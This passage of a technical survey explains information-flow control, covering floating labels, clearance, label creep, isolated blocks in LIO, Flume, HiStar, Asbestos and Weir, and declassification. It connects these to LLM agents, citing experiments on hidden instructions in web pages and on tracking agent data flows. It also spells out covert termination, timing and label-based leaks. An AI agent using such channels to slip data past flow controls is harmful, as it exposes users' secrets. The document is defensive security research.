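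Dai and colleagues tested vocabularies of different sizes on the same set of tasks. Without any defence, 69.3% of attacks succeeded.

| Tags | Attacks that succeeded | False alarms on harmless tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.1% | 5.4% | 88.7% |
| 7 | 12.7% | 5.9% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 6.1% | 91.2% |
| 14 | 8.9% | 7.4% | 91.5% |

Increasing the number of tags from four to seven removed far more attacks than doubling it from seven to fourteen. The difference between seven and ten tags may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for seven runs from 9.9% to 16.2%. Each larger vocabulary also came with new blocking rules, so the test cannot separate the benefit of finer tags from that of a stricter policy. The fourteen-tag version, for example, adds a payment tag and a rule that checks the account and the amount.

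In a fifth run, Dai and colleagues kept all seven tags but let only three pass from one agent to the next. The attack success rate rose to 22.8%, about the same as with four tags.

An agent can accumulate many of the available tags even when the set is small. SafeFlow has seven tags, and an agent that reads a credentials file and then a web page containing hidden instructions already carries three of them. Drafting an email about what it read adds a fourth.

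## Floating labels and clearance

When a program asks to read data whose label is above its own, a system can either refuse the read or allow it and raise the program's label to cover the new data. A label that rises automatically in this way is called a floating label. The high-water mark in ADEPT-50 was an early example.

### Refusing the read

HiStar, an operating system that Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues presented in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (2006), does not raise labels automatically. Files and other stored objects keep the labels they received at creation. A running program can raise its own label, but it must request the change before reading data that requires the higher label. Flume, an extension to Linux, has the same rule, as Krohn and Tromer explain in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* (2009). These labels are fixed in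 the sense that they change only on explicit request.

When the system refuses a read, it notifies the program of the conflict while the program still has its old label. Suppose the mail assistant, running at L, tries to open the salary letter, which is H. The system refuses, and the assistant can send A the notice about office hours before it requests the label H and tries again.

The drawback is that someone has to know what the program will read. A program written without labels in mind never makes the request. According to *Information flow control for standard OS abstractions*, moving the wiki program MoinMoin to Flume meant changing 2% of its code. The change was small, but it required programmers who understood both the wiki and its labels.

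Sometimes a small launcher can choose the label instead. Zeldovich and colleagues ran ClamAV, a virus scanner with over 40,000 lines of code, from a 110-line program called wrap, which gave the scanner its restricted label before starting it. The scanner could examine the user's files but could not pass anything to the network, and only wrap could report the result to the user. This works because it is easy to predict what a virus scanner will read, whereas someone launching a mail assistant doesn't know which messages and web pages it will need that day.

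### Raising the label in LIO

With a floating label, nobody has to make that prediction. LIO, a library for the programming language Haskell, uses one, and *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2017) sets out its rules. LIO keeps two labels for a running computation. The current label, written P here, protects everything the program has in scope. The clearance, C, is the highest label that P may reach. For data labeled D, the main rules are:

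```
read the data:             P := P ⊔ D,  if P ⊔ D ⊑ C
create the data:           allowed if P ⊑ D and D ⊑ C
lower the clearance to N:  C := N,  if P ⊑ N and N ⊑ C
```

Writing to existing data follows the second rule if the program cannot observe whether the write worked. If it can, the write also counts as a read, and LIO raises P to D, according to its documentation on Hackage, the public archive of Haskell libraries. A program at L that saves one line to an H file and can see whether the write worked ends up at H, although the write reveals very little about the file.

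Programs can also hold a value in a sealed form that carries its own label. They can pass it around and inspect its label without changing P, which rises only when they open it. Stefan and colleagues use this in λChair, a website for reviewing conference papers. When Alice, an author, asks for a list of her submissions, the database returns everyone's papers in sealed form. If the site opened Bob's paper as well as hers, its label would rise above that of Alice's browser and it could no longer send her a response. The site therefore compares the labels first and opens only the papers that Alice may read.

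Suppose B's assistant is an LIO program whose labels are sets of permitted readers, so a smaller set is a higher label. The assistant starts with the label {A, B, C, D}. B has set its clearance to {B, C} so that C can see any result, whatever the assistant reads. The assistant adds lines to the team notes, a file that A, B and C may read.

| Step | The program | Check | Result | Current label afterwards |
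|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the staffing memo, {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} ⊑ {B, C} | allowed | {A, B, C} |
| 2 | writes to the team notes, {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} ⊑ {A, B, C} | allowed | {A, B, C} |
| 3 | reads the budget, {B, C, D} | {B, C} ⊑ {B, C} | allowed | {B, C} |
| 4 | writes to the team notes again | {B, C} ⊑ {A, B, C} | refused | {B, C} |
| 5 | reads the salary letter, {B} | {B} ⊑ {B, C} | refused | {B, C} |

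Step 4 fails because the new line could reveal something about the budget to A, and step 5 fails because of the clearance. LIO reports each refusal as an exception, an error that the program can catch, so the assistant can still write B and C a digest of the memo and the budget. Many other run-time monitors stop the whole program at the first violation.

If the assistant had started with the fixed label {B, C}, which is high enough to read both the memo and the budget, step 2 would also have failed. A floating label rises only when a read requires it, so early writes have the best chance of succeeding.

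### Do floating labels cure creep?

Floating labels save programmers the work of requesting labels and prevent most refused reads. But they mostly change where label creep causes failures, rather than curing it.

Suppose a program reads data whose labels have the join R, then writes to a sink labeled S. A floating label that starts at the bottom rises to R, so the write succeeds only if R ⊑ S. With a fixed label P, the reads require R ⊑ P and the write requires P ⊑ S. Such a P exists only if R ⊑ S, which is the same condition. Floating therefore produces a suitable label automatically if one exists, and otherwise the program fails under both designs.

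The two designs fail at different moments, though. Under the fixed label L, the assistant cannot open the salary letter, and the refusal identifies the file that caused the problem. With a floating label, it opens the letter, reads thirty other things, and then cannot send A the notice about office hours. Any of the thirty-one items could be the cause, and the assistant can no longer avoid reading it. Stefan and colleagues describe label creep as a known weakness of systems that keep one label for a whole computation, so they added a way to run part of a program under a separate label.

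With a floating label, other people can also cause label creep. An untrusted library can return a value with a very high label, and a program that opens it can no longer write anywhere useful. Security researchers call this a poison pill. Asbestos, which has floating labels, had a similar problem because receiving a message could raise the recipient's label. Its designers brought back some refusals by adding "receive labels", which let a process filter out messages that would raise its label more than it wants.

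### What clearance adds

Clearance also brings back refusals, but only above a chosen level. In step 5 of the table, the assistant cannot read the salary letter but can still write for C. Without a clearance, the read would have succeeded, the label would have become {B}, and the digest for C would have failed later. A program can also protect itself from a poison pill by lowering its clearance before it calls an untrusted library.

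Clearance also limits covert channels, which pass information in ways the label checks do not cover, such as through a program's running time. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in Haskell* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a plugin for a paper-reviewing site. The plugin reads a review it is meant to see, then one it is not, and loops forever if the second contains certain text. It never writes anything below its label, so the ordinary rules do not stop it, but anyone who notices that it has hung learns that the review contains that text. If the plugin's clearance covers only the first review, the second read fails and the plugin cannot leak that review's contents.

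Clearance limits the data a program can create as well as the data it can read. Without this limit, a HiStar program that lacks the right to read a secret file might still arrange for a correctly labeled copy of it. If the owner later deleted the original, someone who then gained access to that kind of secret could still read the copy. HiStar therefore stops a program from creating objects above its clearance, and LIO does the same.

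Someone has to choose the clearance, which brings back some of the prediction that floating labels removed. This prediction is easier, since B only has to decide how secret the assistant's work may become and need not list its sources, but B can still get it wrong. With a clearance of {B, C}, for example, the assistant cannot summarise the salary letter even for B alone. A program that lowers its clearance to its current label can't read anything more sensitive from then on, which Stefan and colleagues describe as the reverse of label creep. LIO lets a program lower its clearance for one block of code and restore it afterwards, but otherwise only code with special privileges can raise it again.

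### Losing a file that is already open

LOMAC (Low Water-Mark Mandatory Access Control) applies the low-water mark, the integrity counterpart of the high-water mark, to ordinary operating systems. FreeBSD includes a version, and one has existed for Linux. LOMAC gives integrity labels to processes and files. When a process labeled T reads untrusted data, its label rises to U and it can no longer modify anything trusted.

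Suppose an administrator edits a trusted system settings file in a text editor, then opens a downloaded file in the same editor before saving. This makes the editor untrusted, so the system refuses to save the settings. The editor had write permission when it opened the settings file, but lost it by reading the downloaded file. This problem is known as self-revocation.

Unix normally checks permissions when a program opens a file, and programmers assume that later writes will work unless the disk fills up. A low-water-mark system must check again at each write, because otherwise a process could open every trusted file, read something malicious, and then write it to all of them. An editor that does not expect a write to be refused may lose the administrator's changes.

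Flume would block the editor earlier. A Flume process that carries an integrity tag can read only from sources with the same tag, so the editor could not read the download until it explicitly gave up the tag. The administrator would get an annoying error but could save the settings first.

### The workstation with two labels

The Compartmented Mode Workstation, built for intelligence analysts, gave each file and process two labels. A fixed sensitivity label controlled access, while a floating information label described the contents and rose as more sensitive material came in. John Woodward of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, argued for such a pair in 1987.

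An analyst working in a Top Secret session starts a new document, which gets a Top Secret sensitivity label. If the analyst types in a train timetable, the information label stays Unclassified, and if they then paste in a Secret paragraph, it rises to Secret. Access still depends on the sensitivity label, so the rise blocks nothing and is not label creep as defined so far. A reviewer asked to release the document can see from the information label that it probably contains nothing above Secret, whereas on a system-high computer they would have no record of what went into it.

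That advantage shrinks as the session goes on. The workstation can't determine which sentence an analyst copied from which window, so it must treat information as having flowed wherever it could have. If the analyst reads a Top Secret report and then writes a lunch invitation in the same program, the invitation may get a Top Secret information label, just as it would have in ADEPT-50. The label then doesn't help the reviewer. The analyst also can't send the invitation to an Unclassified destination without a review, because the fixed label forbids that regardless of the information label.

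Both kinds of label could contain compartments, but only information labels could contain markings, according to Oracle's *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling* (2017). Combining two information labels required adjudication, which Oracle defines as finding the label that properly represents both. Woodward prepared the text at MITRE, under the direction of the Defense Intelligence Agency, long before Oracle's edition. The label format was therefore still in published documentation thirty years after his proposal, but that is weak evidence that many people were still using floating information labels.

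### Labels that leak

A label that changes during a run can reveal why it changed. Krohn and Tromer demonstrate this with a process p that has read a secret, the two bits 01, and carries the tag t. It wants to pass them to a process q, which has an empty label and must keep it. Under floating labels like those of Asbestos, the two can cooperate as follows:

1. q starts two helper processes with empty labels, one for each bit, and writes down 00 as its first guess.
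2. For each bit that is 0, p sends the matching helper a message. The system delivers it and raises that helper's label to {t}. For a bit that is 1, p does nothing.
3. After an agreed time, each helper that has received nothing tells q to change its bit to 1. These helpers still have empty labels, so the system allows it.

The first helper received a message and stays silent. The second received none, so q changes its second bit and now has 01, with its label still empty. With n helpers, the pair can leak n bits per round. Krohn and Tromer estimate that Asbestos, which creates processes very quickly, could leak kilobits per second this way.

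The attack fails in Flume because each helper must choose its label before it knows whether a message is coming. If it raises its label to {t}, it can receive from p but cannot write to q, and if it doesn't, p's message never arrives. Krohn and Tromer proved noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume, but the proof does not cover the implementation or leaks through shared hardware.

The leak they attribute to floating labels depends more specifically on one process being able to raise another's label. In Asbestos, a process with a secret can do this to a process without one by sending it a message. In LIO, a program's label rises only when the program itself reads something, and a program at H cannot write to anything at L. If p had a mailbox labeled {t}, the label of a helper that looked inside would rise to {t} whether or not the helper found a message, so q could learn nothing from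 an unchanged label.

LIO would lose this protection if the labels on its stored data could float as well. Buiras and colleagues examine this for references, which are storage cells that a program can read and overwrite. Mutable labels would be convenient for a web application's log, which could start at L and rise to H only if somebody wrote a secret to it. But suppose each write raised the cell's label to that of the writer. A program could then leak a secret bit as follows, using LIO's way of running a block of code under a separate label:

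```
create cell, labeled L
in a block with its own label:
    read secret                      (the block is now at H)
    if secret then write to cell     (the cell's label becomes H)
back at L: if the cell's label is H, secret is true
```

The program never reads what is in the cell, because the label alone gives it the answer.

A cell's label is itself data, so Buiras and colleagues give it a label of its own. This second label is the program's current label when it creates the cell, and it never changes. A program may raise a cell's label only if the program's current label is at or below the second label. In the attack, the program creates the cell at L, so the second label is L. Inside the block the program is at H, and since H ⊑ L does not hold, it cannot raise the cell's label. The write fails too, because the cell is still at L. In their model a failed write never finishes, so an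 observer might still learn the bit by noticing that the program has hung, which is a covert channel like the one in the plugin example.

The application can still use its log, but it has to raise the log's label to H before it reads any secret. The log is then at H whatever the secret is. This again requires the programmer to predict what the program will read. Buiras and colleagues offer an automatic version that avoids this. Whenever the program's label is about to rise, the system first raises the label of every such cell to the same level, so the program can always write to them.

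This brings back the problem of the shared spelling dictionary. If a block of code reads one secret, all the cells rise to H and stay there after the block ends. The rest of the program returns to L, but rises to H as soon as it reads any of them. An untrusted block could raise the cells deliberately to make the code that called it rise too. Buiras and colleagues therefore let the programmer list the cells that a block may use, and only those rise, whether or not the block writes to them.

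## Finer labels and isolated sub-computations

When LIO runs a block of code under its own label, a secret read inside the block does not restrict the rest of the program. A system can get a similar effect by labeling units smaller than a whole program, such as single values. Both approaches reduce over-tainting because less data shares one label.

### What one label covers

Suppose the mail assistant opens the salary letter, which is H, and then has to send A the notice about office hours. The effect of opening the letter depends on the system's granularity, meaning the size of the unit that carries a label:

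| Unit with its own label | Example | What becomes H when the assistant opens the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | a system-high computer | nothing new, since everything was already H |
| Process | HiStar, Flume | everything in the running program |
| Component | one screen of a phone app | that screen, and anything that shares memory with it |
| Value | a language that labels each variable's contents | the letter and whatever the program computes from it |
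| Field | a record with a label on each part | the salary figure, but not the letter's date |

Operating systems mostly use one label per process, and programming languages mostly label variables or values, according to Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2018), in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back*. A two-line program shows the difference:

```
s := read(letter)          the letter is H
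write(public channel, 42)  the channel is L
```

If the process has a single label, the first line raises it to L ⊔ H = H. The second line then requires H ⊑ L, which is false, so the system blocks it. The system records only that the program has read a secret, not which values came from it, so it must treat the number 42 as if it came from the secret.

Vassena and colleagues describe a small language that labels every value. The program also has a program counter label for the branch it is executing. The first line gives s the label H and leaves the program counter label at L. The constant 42 takes the program counter label, L, so the write succeeds.

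The second label matters when the program branches on a secret. Suppose the second line writes 42 only if the salary in s is above 50,000. Inside that branch the program counter label is L ⊔ H = H, so 42 is labeled H and the system blocks the write. It is right to do so, because the appearance of 42 would reveal that the salary is above 50,000.

After the branch, the program counter label returns to L. Lowering the label in this way can leak information, as in Fenton's example, where b ends up equal to the secret a. Buiras and colleagues describe a rule that prevents this copying by forbidding a program to raise the label of a public variable inside a secret branch. Under this rule, Fenton's program stops at its third line if a is false and runs to the end if a is true, so anyone who can see whether it finished still learns a.

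Finer labels also require more work. In a coarse-grained system, a programmer can often protect everything in a process with one annotation, whereas a fine-grained system needs labels on individual pieces of data. Vassena and colleagues' security proofs were 43% to 74% longer for the fine-grained languages than for the coarse-grained ones.

Finer labels also do not help after a program has merged its data. If the program extracts the train times from an H digest, the extracted text is still labeled H.

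### A block with its own label

Besides its floating label and sealed values, LIO has an operation called toLabeled. The programmer gives toLabeled a block of code and a label R for the block's result. If the program's current label is P, LIO then does the following:

1. It stores P.
2. It runs the block to the end. Reads inside the block raise the current label as usual, say to P′.
3. It checks that P′ ⊑ R, and the operation fails if this does not hold.
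4. It sets the current label back to P and gives the rest of the program the result, sealed under R.

R must also lie within the program's clearance. Without the seal in step 4, a block could read the salary letter and return its text to a program labeled L.

The programmer has to choose R before the block runs because sealing the result under P′, the label the block actually reached, could leak a secret. A program may inspect the label on a sealed value without opening it. For example, a block could open the salary letter and then open something even more restricted only if the letter mentioned a pay cut. The rest of the program would then learn about the pay cut from the label on the result. Choosing R in advance keeps the label the same whether or not the letter mentions a pay cut.

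LIO restores the label but does not undo the block's writes. Whatever the block wrote to a storage cell stays there, under a label at least as high as the block's label when it wrote.

Suppose B asks the assistant to summarise the salary letter, which only B may read, and to send A the notice about office hours. The assistant starts with the label {A, B, C, D}:

| Step | The program | Check | Current label afterwards |
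|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts a block with R = {B} | {A, B, C, D} ⊑ {B} | {A, B, C, D} |
| 2 | inside the block, opens the letter and summarises it | none that fails | {B} |
| 3 | ends the block and seals the summary | {B} ⊑ {B} | {A, B, C, D} |
| 4 | sends A the notice | A is a permitted reader | {A, B, C, D} |
| 5 | in a second block, opens the summary and saves it to B's private notes | {B} ⊑ {B} | {A, B, C, D} |

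The blocks make the order of the two tasks irrelevant, whereas before, opening the letter first made the notice fail. LLM agents can use the same technique by doing a restricted read in a separate branch of the conversation.

The block does not help when the later work depends on the secret. Suppose B wants A to hear about new office hours only if the letter confirms a new contract. The program must then open the block's result before it decides whether to send the notice. The program's label rises to {B} and the send fails, which is correct because the notice would be an implicit flow from the letter to A.

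### What the end of a block reveals

The program cannot continue until the block has finished, so the block can pass on a secret by never finishing. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Addressing Covert Termination and Timing Channels in Concurrent Information Flow Systems*, set out the attack and a defence. Buiras (2016), in *Securing functional programs with floating-label information-flow control*, reprints the paper with later work on LIO. In simplified form, the attack on a secret number between 0 and 65,535 is:

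```
for i = 0, 1, 2, ..., 65535:
    toLabeled H:
        open the secret
        if the secret equals i, loop forever
    write "It is not i" to the public channel
```

If the secret is 4, the program prints that the secret is not 0, 1, 2 or 3, and then hangs. Every label check succeeds, because the line that prints runs at L and never reads the secret.

This leak is slow in a program that does one thing at a time. The attacker tries the possible values one by one, so each extra bit in the secret doubles the work, and earlier tools accepted the risk. Threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side, make the attack fast. The attacker starts one thread for each bit of the secret, and each thread hangs inside its block if its bit is 0 and otherwise prints a message. A hung thread does not hold up the others, so 64 threads reveal a 64-bit number, whereas the first attack might need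 2⁶⁴ rounds.

A block can also leak a secret by finishing late. In another attack from the 2012 paper, one thread opens a secret inside a block, sleeps for five seconds if the secret is true, and then prints "True" publicly. A second thread sleeps for one second and prints "False". The second word printed is always the value of the secret, because "True" comes last only if the first thread slept. The attacker needs no clock. Other researchers had used a larger version of this attack to extract a credit card number.

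In response, the version of LIO with threads replaced toLabeled with two operations. The forkLIO operation starts the block in a new thread and immediately returns a handle to the future result, so the program can continue without waiting. The waitLIO operation raises the program's label to R and then waits for the result, so a program that could notice a hung block can no longer write anything public.

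With these operations, if the attacker's loop leaves out the wait, the program prints all 65,536 lines whatever the secret is. If the loop includes the wait, the program's label rises to H in the first round, before any output, and the public write fails. The change has little effect on the mail assistant, which can start a thread to summarise the letter and save the summary to B's notes, and send A the notice straight away.

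Stefan and colleagues also considered allowing only blocks that provably finish. They rejected this because these blocks can still crash, for example by running out of memory, and a crash reveals as much as an endless loop.

Forked threads do not stop an outside observer from learning about secrets by timing the program's output. To limit this leak, the 2012 paper adapts a method that releases output on a schedule, say once every millisecond, and doubles the interval whenever the program misses its slot. An observer still learns something, but only when the interval changes. Buiras also describes an attack through the processor's cache, a small fast memory that threads with different labels share. A secret thread can slow a public one by filling the cache, which makes the order of public outputs depend on the secret. Buiras's remedy is to switch between threads after a fixed number of instructions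 instead of a fixed time.

In *Foundations for Parallel Information Flow Control Runtime Systems* (2019), Vassena, Soeller and colleagues later extended the guarantee to programs that run on several processor cores at once. They designed LIOPAR, a runtime system in which programs explicitly allocate processor time and memory, and proved a form of noninterference that covers timing and whether a program makes progress.

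### One server, many users

Asbestos applies a similar idea to servers, using what it calls event processes. If the 1,000-user web server handled all requests in one ordinary process, that process would have the label {u1, u2} after requests from two users and could reply to neither. A separate ordinary process for each user would keep the labels apart, but each process would need its own memory.

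An Asbestos server loads its code and settings once, then divides into event processes, one for each user's session, each with its own labels. An event process begins with the same view of memory as the server, and the system gives it a private copy of a page only when it changes that page. The other pages are shared, which is why the server that kept its users' data apart needed about 1.5 pages of memory per user.

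A LIO block ends and leaves a sealed result, whereas an event process can keep its label and private pages between requests. User 17's half-completed order therefore stays under {u17} until user 17 returns. Separating sessions this way does not help with data they all share. An event process labeled {u17} cannot add one to a public count of visits unless someone with authority allows the release, because the new total would depend on user 17's request.

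Vassena and colleagues group event processes with similar mechanisms in other operating systems, including HiStar. They say these mechanisms compensate for coarse tracking but require developers to divide their applications into compartments.

### Separate copies of an Android app

Weir makes this division for apps written without labels in mind. An Android app's components, such as its screens and background services, run in one process by default and share its memory. In the main example in *Towards Practical Data Secrecy in Modern Operating Systems* (Nadkarni, 2017), a user opens a confidential contract in the document viewer of WPS Office. The same viewer also has a published paper open, which the user wants to print. Both documents are in one process, so a label for the whole process would restrict the paper as well as the contract.

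Android could start every component in its own process, but some apps would crash. For example, the print screen may use a variable that the viewer set up earlier, and that variable would be missing in a new process. When a request came from a different secrecy context, earlier Android systems either killed the existing process or made the request wait until the app closed.

Label explosion is worse in background components, because a single copy may serve many apps. With a floating label, the copy takes on the label of every app that contacts it and passes the combined label back to them. Nadkarni adds that if such labels reach files, the explosion survives a restart of the phone.

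Nadkarni compares three designs using two abstract components. For the document viewer, if the contract carries the tag t and the viewer starts with an empty label, they give these results:

| Design | Opening the contract | The published paper afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit labels | refused, because the viewer never asked for {t} | unaffected |
| Floating labels | allowed, and the viewer's label rises to {t} | shares the label {t}, so the viewer cannot freely send it out |
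| Floating labels with separate instances | allowed, in a new copy of the viewer labeled {t} | unaffected, in the old copy |

An office app written before Weir existed could not ask for {t}, so the first design would stop the user from opening the contract at all. The third is Weir's, and its technical name is lazy polyinstantiation. "Polyinstantiation" means running several instances of the same thing, and "lazy" means that Weir creates an instance only when it needs one. When a component with the label K calls another component, Weir takes these steps:

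1. If an instance of the called component is already running in a process labeled K, Weir delivers the call to it.
2. Otherwise it creates a new instance. If the app already has a suitable process labeled K, the new instance goes there.
3. If not, Weir also starts a new process labeled K.

A component can run only in a copy of the process the developer assigned to it. Components the developer meant to run together therefore still do, and they can access their shared variables.

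In an example from Nadkarni, an app has two screens in one process and a background service in another. One caller with the empty label and another labeled {L1} each open the first screen, which opens the second, which starts the service. A third caller, labeled {L2}, contacts only the service. Weir ends up with seven component instances in five processes, whereas creating everything in advance for all three labels would have taken nine instances in six processes.

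Weir separates files in the same way. An instance labeled {t} can read the ordinary files, and when it changes one, the system saves the change in a copy that only instances labeled {t} can read. The app can still use its settings file without adding the tag to the original.

Separate instances also prevent an attack on floating labels that Krohn and Tromer described. In the attack, a process p leaks the bits 01 by raising one helper's label and leaving the other's unchanged. Under Weir, p's message goes to a new instance of the first helper, and the original instance keeps its empty label. Both original helpers therefore report a 1, and the receiving process gets 11 whatever the secret was. Weir does not address covert channels such as shared processor hardware.

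### What the extra instances cost

Nadkarni and colleagues report that Weir adds less than 4 milliseconds to the start of a component. The dissertation gives the average times over 50 runs on a Nexus 5 phone:

| Operation | Unmodified Android | Weir, with a label | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a screen | 20.1 ms | 20.8 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Start a background service | 13.9 ms | 17.4 ms | 3.4 ms |
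| Start a component that supplies data | 4.5 ms | 7.9 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Start a process | 127.2 ms | 133.0 ms | 5.8 ms |

The differences are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the labeled service alone is 4.8 milliseconds either way. A user would not notice delays of this size.

The last row compares a process start under Weir with a process start under ordinary Android. If the office app is already running, though, ordinary Android can open the contract in the existing process, while Weir has to start another one. The first call with a new label can therefore take about 133 milliseconds longer, but later calls with that label avoid the delay.

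Start times also grow with the number of instances. Starting a service with 100 differently labeled instances took about 42 milliseconds longer. This was a worst case, because Weir searched the list in order and the matching instance was always last. Nadkarni argues that Android would reclaim memory from low-priority components, but did not measure the extra battery or storage use.

The greater drawback for users is that their data no longer appears in one place. *Weir* (2016), the project's web page at North Carolina State University, describes a test in which the list of recent apps shows the messaging app twice, each instance with different text. Nadkarni tried the email app K-9 Mail with both work and personal data. The work instance could attach both work and ordinary documents, while the personal instance offered only ordinary ones. The work instance also had its own copy of the contacts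 database, which lacked any personal contact the user added after Weir made the copy.

The separation also hinders tasks that need data from two sources. Nadkarni suggests that the phone may need a trusted system app that Weir does not divide into instances to show files tagged t1 and files tagged t2 in one list. Such an app would have a floating label, so it would be subject to the creep that the separate instances were meant to prevent.

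### Coarse tracking can be as precise as fine tracking

Vassena and colleagues proved that, in systems that track labels while a program runs, coarse-grained tracking does not have to block more harmless programs than fine-grained tracking. Researchers had believed for decades that it must, because it records less. Vassena and colleagues defined two small programming languages, one with a label on every value and one with a floating label for the whole computation. They showed how to translate any program in either language into the other while preserving its behaviour, and checked the proofs with Agda, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Earlier work had a similar result for systems that check labels before a program runs.

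The translation from fine to coarse relies on isolated blocks. Here is the idea on a short program, with per-value labels on the left and a single program label on the right:

```
s := read(letter)        s := toLabeled H (read(letter))
t := read(timetable)     t := toLabeled L (read(timetable))
d := digest(s, t)        d := toLabeled H (digest(open s, open t))
send(t, A)               send(open t, A)
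```

On the left, s and d are H, t is L, and the send succeeds. On the right, the program's label rises to H only inside the first and third blocks, so it is L at the last line. Opening t leaves the label at L, and this send succeeds too. In the coarse language without blocks, the first line of the left-hand program would raise the label to H permanently, and the system would block the send.

The opposite translation needs an operation that deliberately raises the program counter label. If a fine-grained program raises it to H after reading a secret, every later constant, including 42, gets the label H, as it would in a coarse-grained program. Vassena and colleagues suggest that developers could write part of an application in the coarse language, with few annotations, and have a compiler translate it for a fine-grained system.

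Tracking precision depends on how a program is divided as well as on the size of the labeled unit. A process-wide label can be as precise as labels on individual values if the program does each sensitive calculation in its own block. If the program puts everything into a single value, labeling each value is no more precise than labeling the whole process.

The result requires the coarse language to have an operation like toLabeled and the fine one to have the operation that raises the program counter label. It applies to languages in which a program can inspect labels as it runs. The security guarantee does not cover whether a program finishes, so it does not rule out the attack in which a block hangs when the attacker guesses the secret.

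The proof concerns which programs the two systems can express, not how efficiently those programs run. Vassena and colleagues call their translation a naive way of dividing a program into compartments, and a translated program may contain far more blocks than a programmer would write by hand. Because the method rewrites the source program, it also cannot separate data inside a step that the translator must treat as a single operation.

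## Declassification and endorsement

An isolated block keeps a restricted read from affecting unrelated work. It does not help if the program that writes the output has itself read the restricted data, or if the output must contain some of that data. Somebody then has to lower a label, by declassification if the data is secret or by endorsement if it is untrusted.

Label creep makes these releases frequent. Suppose the mail assistant opens the salary letter and then writes twelve messages to people who aren't allowed to read it. All twelve fail the label check, including those about office hours and train times, so B needs twelve releases even though none of the messages would have revealed anything secret.

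*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FLOWSEAL, a system that tracks the private records an LLM agent has read and checks every outgoing message. After the agent has read one such record, the labels block any message to an unfamiliar recipient unless a separate release step approves it. The agent completed 72.4% of its harmless tasks with the release step working, and none when the researchers made the step refuse everything. The test was hard for labels because every recipient was unfamiliar and the simulated data owners ignored all requests for permission.

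Older information-flow systems also needed a way to weaken their own restrictions. Myers and Liskov observe that all practical systems include one, because strict control rules out too many real applications.

### The original or a copy

A release can change the label on the original data, or it can leave the original alone and let one copy out. Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, call these relabelling and copying release. Relabelling is like changing the classification of a military document. If B relabels the salary letter from {B} to {A, B}, A may read it from then on. With a copying release, B lets one message that quotes the letter go to A. The letter stays at {B}, so if A deletes the message, A cannot get another copy from the letter.

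Relabelling the letter removes a cause of creep, because the label of a program that opens it later rises only to {A, B}. It doesn't lower a context label that has already risen to {B}. B could relabel the whole context, but that would also release everything else the assistant has read. A copying release is narrower but leaves the context label unchanged, so the next message needs its own release.

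Broberg and colleagues use "declassification" only for changes to data, not for changes to the policy. If B adds A to the list of people cleared for payroll data, that is a policy change. A can now read all of the data, though its labels stay the same.

### The secret or a function of it

A program can also release something it has computed from a secret, such as an average salary or the result of a login attempt. The lecture notes *Relaxing Noninterference* use a password check with a numeric PIN to introduce rules that permit selected flows because someone has judged in advance that they pose little threat.

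Whether it is safe to declassify a program's answers depends on how often it gives them. For a random four-digit PIN, each wrong guess rules out one of 10,000 possibilities. Someone with three guesses has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, but with unlimited guesses they will always succeed. Publishing an average repeatedly can also reveal a secret. If ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and the published figure becomes 51,000 when an eleventh joins, anyone can work out that the newcomer earns 11 × 51,000 − 10 × 50,000 = 61,000, provided nobody else's pay has changed.

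### Rare or routine

Work stops if releases are rare, as it did in FLOWSEAL without its release step. If releases are routine, most of what leaves the system goes through them, so the labels protect data only as well as the release code, or the person approving the release, can distinguish harmless outputs from harmful ones.

Multilevel military systems leave the decision to declassify to trusted processes. A program that prepares Unclassified extracts from Secret reports, for example, has to read Secret data and write Unclassified data. The flow rules forbid this, so the administrators exempt the program. The rules still hold for every other program, but no label check stops a bug in the exempt one from copying a whole Secret paragraph into an extract. A careful reviewer can read the code of one small exempt program. If the print server, the mail gateway and the backup software also need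 exemptions, the reviewer has to trust much of the system without label checks.

Myers and Liskov criticise these exemptions for lying outside the model and for assuming that there is someone everybody trusts. In their own model, a label lists policies, each naming an owner and the readers that owner permits, and a program can weaken only the policies of owners it has authority to act for. For example, Bob's finished tax form carries one policy from Bob and one from the firm that prepared it. The firm can remove only its own policy, so a bug in its release code could expose its database but not Bob's income. Releases may be just as frequent in this model, but each one puts less data at risk.

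Databases can release data through a declassifying view, a stored query with the authority to release its own result. IFDB, which Schultz and Liskov (2013) built by adding information-flow control to PostgreSQL, supports such views. If a conference keeps its committee members' names and home addresses in one restricted table, a declassifying view could return only the names, without the table's restriction. Any web page could then show the committee list without needing that authority.

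Programmers then have to check one query instead of every page that uses it. But if someone later adds the address column to the view, those pages can all publish addresses, and the labels will not prevent it. Schultz and Liskov report that IFDB caught several security bugs in two web applications and ran a real application as fast as ordinary PostgreSQL. That is good evidence for tracking labels in a database, but it does not show whether programmers will choose the right columns for a view.

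### Limits on a single release

A system that must release some information can still restrict each release. Broberg and colleagues discuss four kinds of restriction, taken from earlier work by Sabelfeld and Sands: what a program may release, who controls the release, where in the program or among the security levels it may happen, and when it may happen. For example, a seller might release a document only after the buyer has paid.

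A limit on how much information a release can carry holds even if the program making the release is hostile. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among five categories carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A 500-character reply, at eight bits per character, can carry up to 4,000 bits, enough for several passwords and an account number. Some LLM agents apply this limit by letting a quarantined model return only a yes or no or one of a few fixed values.

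The limit has two weaknesses. Even a single bit can be harmful, such as whether a colleague has a certain illness. Small releases also add up, so 4,000 yes-or-no answers can carry as much information as the long reply. For Bob's tax forms, Myers and Liskov suggest addressing this through pricing. Each form may reveal a little about the firm's database, which the firm can accept if it charges more per form than the information is worth to Bob.

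A single-use release covers one message and then lapses, as the approvals in *APPA* do. A mistaken approval by B therefore affects only that message. But B has to answer twelve prompts in a morning instead of one, and may read the twelfth less carefully than the first.

Limiting who may trigger a release keeps others from triggering one directly, but they may still be able to influence a release that an authorized party triggers.

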